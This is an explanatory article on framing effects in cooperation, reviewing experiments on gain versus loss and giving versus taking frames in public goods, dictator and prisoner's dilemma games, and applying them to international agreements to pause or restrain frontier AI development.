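# Does presenting AI safety agreements as mutual gains rather than sacrifices change cooperation?

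## What is the difference between a gain frame and a sacrifice frame?

A frame is a way of describing a choice that makes some features stand out. Psychologists and economists have studied how frames change people's choices for half a century, mostly using gambles, games played for small sums and survey questions about public policy. Agreements to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer subject. In a restraint agreement, firms or states agree to slow, cap or set conditions on the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Advocates can describe such an agreement in terms of what every party gains, what every party gives up, or the shared disaster it protects against.

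Under the standard theory of rational choice, describing the same agreement as a gain or a sacrifice should not change people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use the term description invariance for the requirement that equivalent formulations of a problem produce the same order of preference, and they report that people systematically violate it. It is harder to say whether people would do so with an AI agreement, and whether an effect found in survey answers would carry over to a signed agreement, partly because researchers use "framing" to mean several different things.

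### One halt, four descriptions

Suppose two states agree that for twelve months no company on their territory will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. If either state breaks the agreement, the other is no longer bound by it. A minister could present this agreement in four ways without changing its terms.

| Frame | What the minister might say | What the listener is led to count |
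|---|---|---|
| Mutual gain | "Both countries get a year to test the systems they have." | What each party gets by joining |
| Sacrifice | "Both countries give up a year of progress." | What each party pays by joining |
| Loss avoidance | "The halt spares both countries an accident that neither could contain." | The harm that joining prevents |
| Race | "This is a race, and a year's halt could decide who loses it." | Each party's position relative to its rival |

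Sacrifice and loss avoidance both concern losses, but they give a listener who hates losses opposite incentives. Joining means losing the year of progress, which is a reason to stay out, while staying out leads to the accident, which is a reason to join. An experiment that compares gains with losses therefore does not necessarily show how gains compare with sacrifices. A finding that "loss frames work" might even be evidence against the mutual-gain frame without being evidence for the sacrifice frame.

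Research on climate messages has faced a similar confusion. Bilandzic, Kalch and Soentgen split the usual pair of gain and loss into three: the good results of acting, the bad results that acting avoids, and the bad results of not acting. Messages about avoided harm raised people's willingness to make sacrifices for the climate, whereas messages about good results raised hope, which then lowered that willingness. The researchers hoped the messages would make sacrifice acceptable, but none of the three is itself a sacrifice frame.

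### Four manipulations under one name

Framing experiments have varied at least four things, one of which is whether outcomes are described as gains or losses. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) divides framing effects into three types, which Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) later tested together on 102 people. Risky choice framing applies to a choice between a sure option and a gamble, attribute framing to a single property of a thing (a success rate or the matching failure rate), and goal framing to the consequences of acting or not acting. The minister's mutual-gain and loss-avoidance lines are goal frames. The sacrifice line does not fit the scheme well, because it describes what is given up by acting but leaves out the purpose.

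Other experimenters change the act itself, asking people either to give to a common fund or to refrain from taking from one. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, classify this as a kind of valence framing because the starting point changes. They use "label framing" only for changes in wording that leave the incentives and the starting point the same. The standard example, also used in *Another frame, another game?* (2016), is calling the same game either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game".

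A game's name can change the best choice even for a player who cares only about their own payoff, because it can change what that player expects the other to do. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine one game under two names, "let's-get-9" and "let's-get-7". Two players earn 9 each if both choose option *a* and 7 each if both choose *b*. If they choose differently, the one who chose *a* gets nothing and the other gets 8. Economists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating (here, choosing *a*) is each player's best choice if and only if that player expects the other to cooperate. With these payoffs the expectation has to be strong, since *a* pays better on average only when the other player is more than seven-eighths likely to choose it.

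The remaining manipulation is emphasis, where a speaker focuses on either the benefits of a deal or its drawbacks and may introduce arguments the audience had not considered.

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) defines equivalence frames as logically equivalent presentations of the same aspect of an issue, such as two-thirds winning and one-third losing. Emphasis frames select different aspects of the issue. For example, a politician can discuss homelessness as a wrong done to children or as the cost of emergency shelters. These descriptions can both be accurate, but they give different information.

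Only equivalent frames isolate the effect of wording. Suppose everyone accepted that the halt would cut the chance of a serious accident that year from 10% to 5%. The minister could also say that it would raise the chance of a year without one from 90% to 95%. If two randomly chosen groups each heard one version and differed in their support, only the wording could explain the difference. But "a year to test the systems they have" and "a year of progress" given up convey different information. A listener who had never thought about testing might change her mind because she had learned something, which would be neither a framing effect in the strict sense nor a failure of reason. All four of the minister's lines are emphasis frames. In a systematic review of political framing experiments, Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten frames were of this kind.

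Strict equivalence is also harder to achieve than it looks. Brugman points out that a speaker who chooses "two-thirds support the policy" over "one-third oppose it" reveals something about their own position, so logically identical sentences can still carry different information. Even the textbook demonstration, in which people prefer a sure option when the outcomes are lives saved and a gamble when they are lives lost, depends on what the descriptions leave out. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of the problem, reports that the pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention only the people saved, only the people not saved, or both.

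Changing the terms of an agreement is different from changing its frame. If the two states added a clause under which each shared its test results with the other, both would get more from the deal, and any rise in support might come from the clause. If the minister began to speak of mutual gain on the day the clause was added, even careful wording would not make it possible to separate the two effects.

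### Giving, taking and the prisoner's dilemma

Each state may be tempted to keep going while the other halts. Social scientists call this a social dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Their most common laboratory model of it is the public goods game, named after goods that benefit everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute.

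In the version that Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, used, four players hold 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put in a common pot. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (all four contributions added together).

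Each token given creates 1.6 for the group but returns only 0.4 to the giver. If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the contributors get 24 each. If only one player gives everything and the others give nothing, the contributor ends with 8 and the others have 28. A player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by giving them all away, whatever the rest of the group does.

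The same game can begin with a full pot. The players now hold nothing, the pot contains 80 tokens, and each may withdraw up to 20. A player who withdraws *w* tokens earns

*w* + 0.4 × (80 − all four withdrawals added together).

Substituting 20 − *w* for *c* for every player turns the first formula into the second. Players earn 32 each if they all leave the pot alone and 20 each if they all empty it, while a lone taker gets 44 and a lone abstainer gets 8. Economists call it provision when players create the good by giving and maintenance when they preserve it by not taking. The two versions differ in what happens if nobody acts, since each player ends up with 20 when the pot starts empty and 32 when it starts full. Gächter and colleagues found less cooperation when the pot started full.

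The same choice can be described as giving to others or as harming them. In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, Andreoni (1994) had players in groups of five divide 60 tokens each between a private account, which paid its owner 1 cent a token, and a group account, which paid each of the five players half a cent a token. Some players read that investing in the group account would benefit everyone, while others read that every token they put in the private account would cost each of the other players half a cent. To keep the payoffs identical, Andreoni gave the second set of players an automatic 120 cents a round, the amount each would receive if the other four put all their tokens in the group account. Players who read the description of harm contributed about half as much to the group account as those who read the description of benefits.

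A halt on AI training can take either form. One could ask each state to pause training for a year to help create a margin of safety, or to avoid using up a margin that already exists.

With two players and two choices, the public goods problem becomes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state earns 3 if both halt and 1 if both carry on. If only one halts, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. Each state earns more by carrying on, whether the other halts (5 rather than 3) or carries on (1 rather than 0), yet both would earn more if both halted than if both carried on. The wording of an agreement can't settle whether real limits on AI have payoffs like these or leave every party better off.

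The numbers also show the difference between changing the frame and changing the circumstances. An experimenter can first give each player 5 and then describe the results as losses: 2 each if both cooperate, 4 each if neither does, and, if only one cooperates, 5 for that player and nothing for the other. Everybody ends up with the same money as before, so this is an equivalent frame. If the experimenter drops the opening payment but keeps the losses, the players end up poorer, and any change in behaviour may be a response to that.

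The race description has a more drastic effect. A listener who takes it literally will care only about relative gains, meaning how much her state gains compared with its rival. The gap between the two states is zero whether both halt or both carry on, so halting together is worth nothing to her, and halting alone puts her state 5 behind. A minister who describes an agreement as mutually beneficial but also talks about winning the race is asking the public to judge it by two incompatible measures.

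### Reference points and loss aversion

Prospect theory, the psychological theory of choice that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, gives the usual explanation for why gains and losses feel different. People judge an outcome as a change from a reference point, the state of affairs against which they count gains and losses. In the 1992 version the value of a change *x* is

*x*^0.88 if *x* is a gain, and −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 if *x* is a loss.

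The exponent of 0.88 means that each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Both figures are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money.

The reference point could matter a lot in the public goods game. A player who starts from the 20 tokens in hand sees full cooperation as a gain of 12, which is worth 8.9 under the formula, while a player who already expects 32 sees the collapse of cooperation as a loss of 12, which is worth −20.0. This difference is the argument for warning people about what they stand to lose.

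A sacrifice frame encourages the player to count the 20 tokens paid as a loss, worth −31.4, and the 32 tokens returned as a separate gain, worth 21.1. The sum is −10.3, so a deal that would leave every player 12 tokens better off looks like a bad one, only because the player valued the payment and the return separately instead of netting them first.

The inputs to this illustration are open to dispute. Tversky and Kahneman write that no formal theory of framing is available. Their formula gives the value of a gain or loss once a person has settled on a reference point, but it does not predict which reference point a minister's sentence will produce or whether the listener will net the costs against the benefits. The exact loss weight matters less, because the sum in the sacrifice example is positive only for people whose loss weight is below roughly 1.5. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates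 of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, which gives a sum of about −6.

Many people may be loss tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than equal gains. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran three surveys with real payoffs on representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, and classed around half of them as loss tolerant. In one test, 60% of the public accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which loses money on average, compared with 28% of undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Loss aversion was also more common among people who scored high on cognitive ability. A warning about losses, or a complaint about sacrifice, may therefore affect voters differently from the students who make up most laboratory samples. Diplomats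 and executives may be closer to the students than to the voters in their loss aversion, but that is a guess based on their education.

### What a frame might change

A reliable framing effect could be a change in any of four outcomes. A frame might change stated support, which is what people tell a pollster about the halt, or whether a government signs. It might also change the depth of the commitment, meaning how far the agreement makes a party depart from what it would have done anyway. For example, two states could easily agree to a compute threshold set above anything either planned to train, but it wouldn't restrain either of them. Finally, a frame might change compliance, meaning whether the parties still hold back in the ninth month, when a company reports that it is ready to train a larger model.

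Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the next. A minister who talks only about gains might secure a signature but later face a public that never heard about the sacrifices. Talking about sacrifices might deter some signatories but leave those who are committed to the agreement. An opinion survey on the day of the announcement could not distinguish between these outcomes.

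Gifford and Comeau's *Message framing influences perceived climate change competence, engagement, and behavioral intentions* tested a contrast close to gain versus sacrifice, comparing "motivational" with "sacrifice" messages about climate change in a sample of 1,038 Canadians. People who had seen the motivational messages felt more competent and more engaged, and reported stronger intentions on several of the 15 behaviours. This favours the positive frame, but the behaviours were individual ones and participants only stated their intentions, so the result is much more relevant to support than to signature, depth or compliance.

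Players in public goods games pay for their choices with real money, so their contributions are closer to compliance than survey answers are. But players in the basic game don't negotiate or make promises, so one who keeps all 20 tokens hasn't broken an agreement.

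## Do people cooperate more by giving than by holding back?

In several experiments, people cooperated more by giving to a common pot than by holding back from taking, even when the payoffs were identical. Other experiments found no difference, and a few found the reverse. The results are hard to compare, partly because some experimenters changed only the description, while others changed where the money started.

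### Helping others or harming them

Andreoni changed only how the game was described. In his positive version, players read that tokens in the group account helped the others, and in his negative version, they read that tokens in the private account harmed the others. The negative instructions gave the example of a player who puts all 60 tokens in the private account and so reduces the earnings of four other people by 30 cents each. A player in either version earned 150 cents if everyone chose the group account, and 60 cents if nobody did.

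Eighty economics students took part, 40 in each version. They played ten rounds, and a computer reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation. In the first round, players put 48% of their tokens in the group account under the positive description and 28% under the negative one. By the tenth round, those shares had fallen to 21% and 1%, and nine in ten players in the negative version gave nothing. Over all ten rounds, the averages were 34% and 16%.

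Someone who cares only about how much other people earn should behave identically in the two versions, since each token has the same effect on earnings in both. Andreoni concluded that people also care about the act itself, and that the good feeling of helping (the "warm glow") is stronger than the bad feeling of harming (the "cold prickle"). He considered whether the negative version had made the selfish choice easier to spot. In a questionnaire after the game, only one of the 80 students failed to work out which choices would earn a player the most. This is some evidence against that explanation, although answers given after ten rounds of practice can't show what the students understood in the first.

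In *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019) repeated the comparison at the University of Oslo and found almost the same gap, with 46% cooperation under the positive description and 26% under the negative. They then tried two games in which a player gains more from acting selfishly when the others cooperate. In one, the return on the common account shrank as the account grew. In the other, players harvested a shared resource, and those who harvested most benefited most from the others' restraint.

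Positive wording did little in either game. In the game with shrinking returns, players went 21% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best group outcome under the positive description, and 18% under the negative. In the harvesting game, players took slightly more than pure self-interest would recommend under both descriptions, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the wording mattered. Isaksen and colleagues see this as a problem for the warm-glow explanation, because a preference for helping over harming ought to show up in all three games. They think it more likely that positive wording leads players to expect cooperation from each other, which does little to encourage cooperation in games where other people's cooperation makes selfishness more profitable. Their evidence is rather thin, because only 12 groups played the game with shrinking returns, and the margin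 of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the standard game.

An experiment in Barcelona didn't reproduce Andreoni's result even in the standard game. In *Frames and Games*, Brandts and Schwieren (2004) gave 144 students ten decisions with different payoffs, under one of three descriptions, including Andreoni's negative one. In results they labelled very preliminary, average contributions did not differ significantly between the descriptions, and changing the payoffs mattered more than changing the wording. But under Andreoni's negative description, more players gave nothing and more gave everything.

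The framing effect probably varies between people. Park (2000) combined Andreoni's experiment with a measure of value orientation, which is roughly how much weight a person puts on other people's payoffs as well as their own. According to Isaksen and colleagues, the effect was stronger for some orientations than for others. Fujimoto and Park later found a slightly weaker effect among women, but there was no robust difference between the sexes in the Oslo data.

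### Reversals and delays

In a classic study, Brewer and Kramer (1986) found the opposite effect. They had 88 undergraduates either contribute to a common resource or take from one, and people left more for the group when they were taking. Brandts and Schwieren contrast this finding with Andreoni's. Contributors also kept more for themselves in large groups than in small ones, while takers behaved much the same in both.

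Brewer and Kramer changed what players did, while Andreoni's players divided tokens between two accounts whichever description they read. This difference can't fully explain the reversal, because Gächter, Kölle and Quercia also compared giving with taking and found more cooperation in giving. Other possible explanations include that Brewer and Kramer's players drew on a pool that could run down, and that the experimenters also varied whether people thought of themselves as individuals or as members of a group.

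Andreoni counted six earlier psychological studies that he considered hard to compare with his own. Four found no significant effect, one matched his result, and one found slightly more cooperation when people took rather than gave. He objected that these experiments used the loaded instructions "give some" and "take some", and that many of them misinformed players about their partners' choices. Often the group also had to reach a threshold before anyone benefited, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because a player does better by contributing when that contribution would bring the group to the threshold.

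A threshold can also delay the effect of a frame. In *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998) had groups play a threshold game for twenty rounds, described either as providing something good or as preventing something bad. Players behaved alike under both descriptions for about five rounds, but then a gap opened and kept growing, so a single-round version of the experiment would have missed it.

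*Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games* (Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue, 2019) compares two versions of a game in which five players each had 60 units at stake. In the provision version, everyone received 185 if at least three players contributed their 60. In the prevention version, everyone received 185 if no more than two players withdrew their 60. Groups' success rate stayed about the same over time in the provision version but fell in the prevention version.

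According to their theory, players shift after each round towards the choice that would have earned them more, but they respond more weakly to reasons for doing less of something than to reasons for doing more of it. People are therefore slow to cut back on whatever their task is, whether contributing or withdrawing. If reasons for doing less count for half as much, provision groups with these payoffs can settle at a 65% chance of each player contributing, while prevention groups end up with no contributors.

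Cartwright and colleagues tested the theory with new experiments in the United Kingdom and China. How the public good game was described made a bigger difference when cooperating brought small benefits than when it brought large ones.

### Costly giving and costly restraint

Gächter and colleagues made the fullest comparison of giving with holding back, using a four-player game in which some groups started with an empty pot and others with 80 tokens in it. They ran four experiments with 876 students at the University of Nottingham. In one, each group played a single round. In the other three, students played 27 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Their groups either changed every round or stayed the same, and in the last experiment, which used fixed groups, members could also punish each other.

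| Setting | Players | Average pot when players gave | Average pot when players held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 288 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| 27 rounds, changing groups | 256 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups | 160 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups with punishment | 172 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

In the single round, groups that began with a full pot ended with 27% less in it than groups that began with an empty one. Of the groups with a full pot, 23% left less than a tenth of it, while no group that began with an empty pot ended with so little. The researchers had expected starting with a full pot to help, since people tend to stick with the status quo.

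When group members kept changing, cooperation collapsed over repeated rounds whether players gave or held back, and the initial gap between the two closed. In a fixed group, a player has a selfish reason to cooperate early, because it may persuade the others to do the same. Keeping groups fixed roughly doubled the average pot when players were giving, but added only 3.6 tokens when they were holding back, a difference small enough to be chance.

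To find out why, the researchers had each player fill in a table before the main game, stating how much they would contribute, or withdraw, for every possible average choice by the other three members of their group. A random draw made the table binding for one player in each group, so careless answers could cost money. The share of conditional cooperators, who cooperated more if others did, was 64% when the pot started empty and 42% when it started full. The share of free riders, who kept everything for themselves whatever the others did, rose from 17% to 28%.

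In the full-pot version, most people did not reliably hold back when others did. This may matter more for agreements than the size of the pot, since many agreements rely on each party being willing to cooperate as long as the others do.

The same measurements may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by repeatedly drawing 60 players for each version from their own participants. Cooperation was lower with a full pot in 70% of the simulations, so a laboratory running one experiment of the usual size would miss the shortfall about three times in ten. The simulated shortfall averaged about 9%, so the 27% from the single-round experiment looks like a high estimate.

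The difference disappeared when players could punish each other. After each round, they could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another group member, up to five times per person. When the pot had started full, players gave heavier punishments to people who had cooperated less than they had, and those people changed their behaviour more in response. Average pots rose above 40 tokens in both versions, but the groups' net earnings rose by less than this suggests, because the pots exclude what players spent on punishing and lost by being punished.

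### Kindness, guilt and confusion

People may cooperate more by giving because players who start with a full pot care less about matching what others do, or because players who start with an empty pot misunderstand the game in a way that looks like cooperation. In *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) tried to distinguish between these explanations with 2,854 participants. They first repeated the comparison online with 703 Americans. In the giving game, 80% of players were conditional cooperators and average cooperation was 52%, compared with 67% and 39% in the holding-back game. The gap is therefore not limited to students in Nottingham.

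The researchers then asked 586 people who had not played the game to rate players' choices from −100 (very unkind) to +100 (very kind). These raters judged leaving all 20 tokens in the pot to be less kind than contributing 20, although the two have the same effect on everyone's earnings. They also judged taking all 20 to be less unkind than contributing nothing. If people see restraint as only mildly generous and taking as only mildly hostile, it makes sense that they feel less need to reciprocate either.

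Guilt doesn't explain the gap. In a separate survey, people expected to feel, if anything, guiltier about emptying the pot than about failing to contribute. "Revealed altruism", a theory Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj proposed in 2008, comes closest to explaining it. The theory holds that people repay a generous act more strongly if it changes the status quo than if it preserves it. A contribution changes what the others can earn, whereas not withdrawing leaves things as they were. But a natural extension of the theory would make contributing nothing look kinder than taking everything, and the survey found the opposite.

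Confusion is the main rival explanation. Using a representative sample of about 2,000 Danes, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström showed in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments* that the description of the game affects how well people understand its incentives. Once the researchers accounted for misunderstandings, the difference in conditional cooperation between giving and taking was no longer statistically significant.

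To check this, Gächter and colleagues gave 696 students eight paid questions about the game before measuring their willingness to cooperate. In the giving version, 13% wrongly thought that someone who wanted to earn as much as possible should contribute more when others did, compared with 5% in the holding-back version. A selfish player who makes this mistake will seem to be a conditional cooperator. After the researchers excluded everyone who had made any mistake about how to pursue a given goal, the gap in conditional cooperation fell from 17 percentage points to 10.

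They conclude that a real difference in preferences remains. But the ten-point gap is barely statistically significant, and Fosgaard and colleagues found no significant gap. The Nottingham team asked its questions before the game and the Danish team asked them afterward, and the Danish participants made more mistakes. Confusion seems to explain a fair part of the advantage of giving, and it is hard to tell how much of the rest would remain among people who had studied the incentives closely.

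### Taking from a person

In dictator game experiments, by contrast, people were more generous when generosity meant holding back. In the standard game, one player, the dictator, starts with a sum of money and can give some to a second player, who has no say. In the "taking game", the second player starts with the money and the dictator can take as much of it as they like. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments and found that recipients ended up with 35.5% of the money when dictators took and 27.5% when dictators gave.

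The effect is fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and many of the studies were too small to detect it. It was larger when the players had earned the money beforehand and when the recipient was a charity. Flage thinks the most likely reason for the effect is that people feel it is wrong to take what belongs to someone else. The choice of verb seems to matter less, since experiments with neutral instructions, such as "transfer", showed much the same difference as those that used "give" and "take".

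Ownership may also explain why the two games disagree. The money in a taking game belongs to a particular person who can't protect it, while the tokens in a common pot belong to no one player, and every player is allowed to withdraw 20. The dictator game also leaves out reciprocity, which is where Gächter and colleagues found restraint to be weak. None of these studies varied ownership and reciprocity within a single game, so these explanations remain conjecture.

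People also dislike having to take from others. Flage describes an experiment by Korenok, Millner and Razzolini in which most dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with the same payoffs, and would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. He warns that asking people to refrain from taking could make participants more generous but lead fewer people to take part.

### Restraint and provision in AI agreements

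Applying these results to AI is an extrapolation, because the participants were mostly students or online workers playing for small sums, and none of the experiments involved AI companies, governments or a negotiated agreement. Still, the distinction between giving and holding back fits the kinds of AI agreement available. In a pause, each party holds back from training a model it could have trained. When parties share safety research or report incidents, each gives the others something they can use.

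If states behaved like the players in Nottingham, they would match each other's contributions to safety research more readily than each other's restraint, and a pause would depend more on inspections and penalties. Gächter and colleagues similarly think that conditional cooperation may be too weak to protect the climate and biodiversity, and that punishment or incentives may be needed. States that deal with each other for years are more like the fixed groups than the changing ones, and in the fixed groups giving continued to produce more cooperation than holding back.

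There is reason to doubt that positive wording would make up the difference. In the two-state example, a state gained 2 by carrying on if its rival halted, but only 1 if its rival carried on too. Isaksen and colleagues built the same incentive into the games where they found no reliable benefit from positive wording. A minister can describe a pause as building a margin of safety, but each state would still be cooperating by not training a model, and its rival would still gain more by breaking the pause than by racing an active competitor.

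Redesigning the agreement may therefore matter more than rewording it. For example, each state could commit a fixed share of its computing power to joint safety tests. Like a partial pause, this would leave less for training, but it would also give the other state a contribution it could see and match. However, any increase in cooperation could come from the tests themselves rather than from the switch to giving.

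Provision also can't always replace restraint. In the laboratory, contributing 20 tokens benefits the pot exactly as much as leaving 20 tokens in it. But two states could report every incident to each other and still train a model that causes an accident. If only a pause would prevent the accident, the laboratory results support enforcing the pause more strongly, but are a poor reason to replace it with a research programme.

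The taking games suggest that asking for restraint might work better if a government saw further training as taking safety from particular people with a right to it, such as the citizens of countries with no frontier developers. But a government that dislikes being cast as a taker can refuse to join the agreement, an option most players in these experiments didn't have.

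## Does describing outcomes as gains rather than losses raise cooperation?

Other experiments keep the players' task the same and change only whether the payoffs are presented as gains or losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes little difference to cooperation on average. Presenting payoffs as losses raises cooperation in some other games and lowers it in others, apparently depending on whether cooperating or defecting (refusing to cooperate) is riskier.

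### From gains to losses

*Gain-loss frames and cooperation in two-person social dilemmas* (de Dreu and McCusker, 1997) includes a game in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4. In the equivalent loss version, each player starts with 4 points and every payoff is 4 points lower, so each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 3 if both defect.

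According to prospect theory, people tend to prefer a sure thing when they stand to gain and a gamble when they stand to lose. This yields a prediction only if one choice is clearly the gamble. In this game, cooperating earns 3 or 0 points and defecting earns 4 or 1, so both choices have the same spread. Cooperating risks the worst outcome, but defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does. A player who cares only about her own points should therefore defect, whatever her attitude to risk.

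Loss aversion, by contrast, suggests that describing outcomes as losses should reduce cooperation. If people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the 1-point advantage of defecting feels like 2 points. De Dreu and McCusker counted 18 earlier studies of social dilemmas and negotiation. Eight found less cooperation when outcomes were described as losses, four found more, and six found no effect.

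### Losses and motives

De Dreu and McCusker thought the studies disagreed because losses strengthen whatever preference a player already has. If a player wants the highest total for the pair and her partner cooperates, the total under gains is 6 when she cooperates and 4 when she defects. Under losses, the totals are −2 and −4, which feel like −4 and −8 if losses count double, so the advantage of cooperating grows from 2 to 4. For a player who cares only about her own points, the advantage of defecting doubles instead.

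The researchers tested this in three experiments. In the first, 81 students at the University of Groningen chose how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. The researchers used these choices to classify 74 of the students as pro-social, individualist or competitive (wanting to beat the other person). The students then played four games without learning what their partners had done.

The second experiment created the motives by giving students lottery tickets for the pair's total points, for their own points, or for their own points minus their partner's. The third experiment repeated this at the University of Illinois. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative.

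| Motive | Groningen, existing motives: gains → losses | Groningen, motives set by pay: gains → losses | Illinois, motives set by pay: gains → losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-social | 53% → 75% | 72% → 89% | 68% → 85% |
| Individualist | 39% → 14% | 47% → 27% | 30% → 12% |
| Competitive | 17% → 20% | 13% → 20% | 23% → 13% |

In all three experiments, pro-social players cooperated more when outcomes were described as losses rather than gains, and individualists cooperated less. Competitive players showed no statistically significant changes, possibly because they cooperated so little to begin with. In the first two experiments, the researchers also asked players what they expected their partners to do, and the answers did not depend on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses.

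The pattern is consistent, but the first experiment had only nine pro-social players under each description, and their increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The Illinois figures are also inconsistent. For both individualist and competitive players, the overall average is lower than the average under either description, when it must fall between the two.

Another limitation of the two experiments that set motives by pay is that a player who earns tickets for the pair's total does best by cooperating, so she no longer faces a social dilemma. Her results suggest that people follow their incentives more closely when outcomes are described as losses, not that they become more willing to make a sacrifice. If the same holds for AI agreements, warning about losses would help most where the terms already make cooperation worthwhile, and could backfire where they don't.

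The earlier studies fit the theory fairly well. Players had instructions to pursue their own outcomes in seven of the eight studies that found less cooperation under losses, and neutral instructions in the six that found no effect. But one of the four that found more cooperation under losses does not fit, because its business students were told to win at the other side's expense. De Dreu and McCusker call this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. Their count also includes experiments that compared giving with taking, such as Brewer and Kramer's, on the assumption that giving feels like a loss.

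### Which choice is the gamble?

*Framing prisoners and chickens*, by de Heus, Hoogervorst and van Dijk (2010), compares the prisoner's dilemma with chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Suppose that swerving, the cooperative choice, earns a driver 3 if the other also swerves and 1 if the other drives on, while driving on earns 4 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. Driving on is the riskier choice, so prospect theory predicts that people will choose it more often when outcomes are described as losses.

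De Heus and colleagues found that players defected more under losses than under gains in chicken, while the frame made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Players' attitudes to risk also predicted their choices in chicken but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The abstract of an author's manuscript of *Framing Prisoners and Chickens* reports the opposite framing effect in chicken. This must be a slip, because it too describes the result as consistent with prospect theory, and only more defection under losses would be.

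Cooperating is risky in the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim a sum of money, and both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. High claims are best for the pair, but each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. In *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2017) had students in Toulouse make claims between €3 and €8, with a bonus and penalty of €3. Another group received €11 in cash and then made claims between −€8 and −€3, so equivalent claims led to the same final earnings in both groups.

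In the main experiment, with 66 students, the average claim in the fifth round was equivalent to €4.96 in the loss condition and €3.51 in the gain condition. In a second experiment, with 78 students, the gap was smaller and had disappeared by the last two of ten rounds.

Students facing losses were more willing to take risks, but they were no more generous when dividing money with a partner. They also understood the game less well, answering 4.2 of 8 quiz questions correctly on average, compared with 5.9 for students facing gains. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore have come from mistakes. With a penalty of only €0.50, cooperation was slightly higher under gains.

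Evans and van Beest (2017), in *Gain-loss framing effects in dilemmas of trust and reciprocity*, found that describing outcomes as losses made people more trusting but did not make those who received trust more likely to reciprocate. The evidence covers 7,464 decisions about whether to trust and 2,723 about whether to reciprocate. When outcomes were described as losses, people deciding whether to trust also paid less attention to how much they could expect to earn. If signing an agreement is like trusting and complying with it is like reciprocating, a warning about losses might attract more signatories without making them more likely to comply.

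The distinction between safe and risky choices doesn't explain every result. A master's thesis, *How to make your roommate volunteer* (Nijhuis, 2017), tested a multiplayer version of the game of chicken, in which one person had to accept a smaller payment for the whole group to benefit. Refusing was the risky choice, yet the 98 participants volunteered more when outcomes were described as losses.

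### Describing a loss and suffering one

Researchers call a situation a loss domain, rather than a loss frame, when no extra opening payment makes up for the losses. Experimenters in China created one online by giving every participant the same ¥40 and then adding or subtracting the result of a prisoner's dilemma. When 237 people played both versions, they cooperated 50% of the time for gains and 36% for losses. When 264 people each played only one version, the rates were 58% and 44%. In a third experiment, people facing losses were more selfish when dividing money and more likely to expect their partners to defect. Their individual loss aversion did not predict how much their cooperation fell.

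The same researchers found no significant difference when the opening payment made up for the losses. They suggest that the larger payment encourages cooperation and the losses discourage it, so the two effects cancel out. The size of the drop under real losses is uncertain. University students in Hong Kong who played a range of prisoner's dilemmas cooperated 35% of the time when playing for gains and 32% when playing for losses.

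A framing experiment can include a small real loss. In the first Groningen experiment, the loss versions of the four games subtracted 28 points in total, but players started with only 22. A player who made the same choices would have finished 6 points lower in the loss versions than in the gain versions.

A minister who says that halting AI development will spare the country an accident is using a loss frame. If an accident had already made both countries poorer, they would be in a loss domain. The Chinese results give some reason to expect less cooperation in that case, but governments would also learn something about the danger from an accident, while people who lose a few yuan in an experiment do not.

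### Avoiding a shared disaster

In the laboratory games closest to catastrophic AI risk, a group must reach a target to prevent a disaster. Andrews, Delton and Kline describe one such game in *Illustration of the threshold public goods game (2)*, from their book *Climate Games*. Each player starts with some money and decides how much to contribute. Players keep whatever they have left if the contributions reach the target, and lose it all otherwise.

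The effect of describing the stakes as losses seems to depend on how many people must contribute. In *Framing effects in public goods*, Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues (2011) compared a group prize that players could win with one they could lose. The loss version raised contributions when the required number of contributors was high, and the gain version raised them when it was low.

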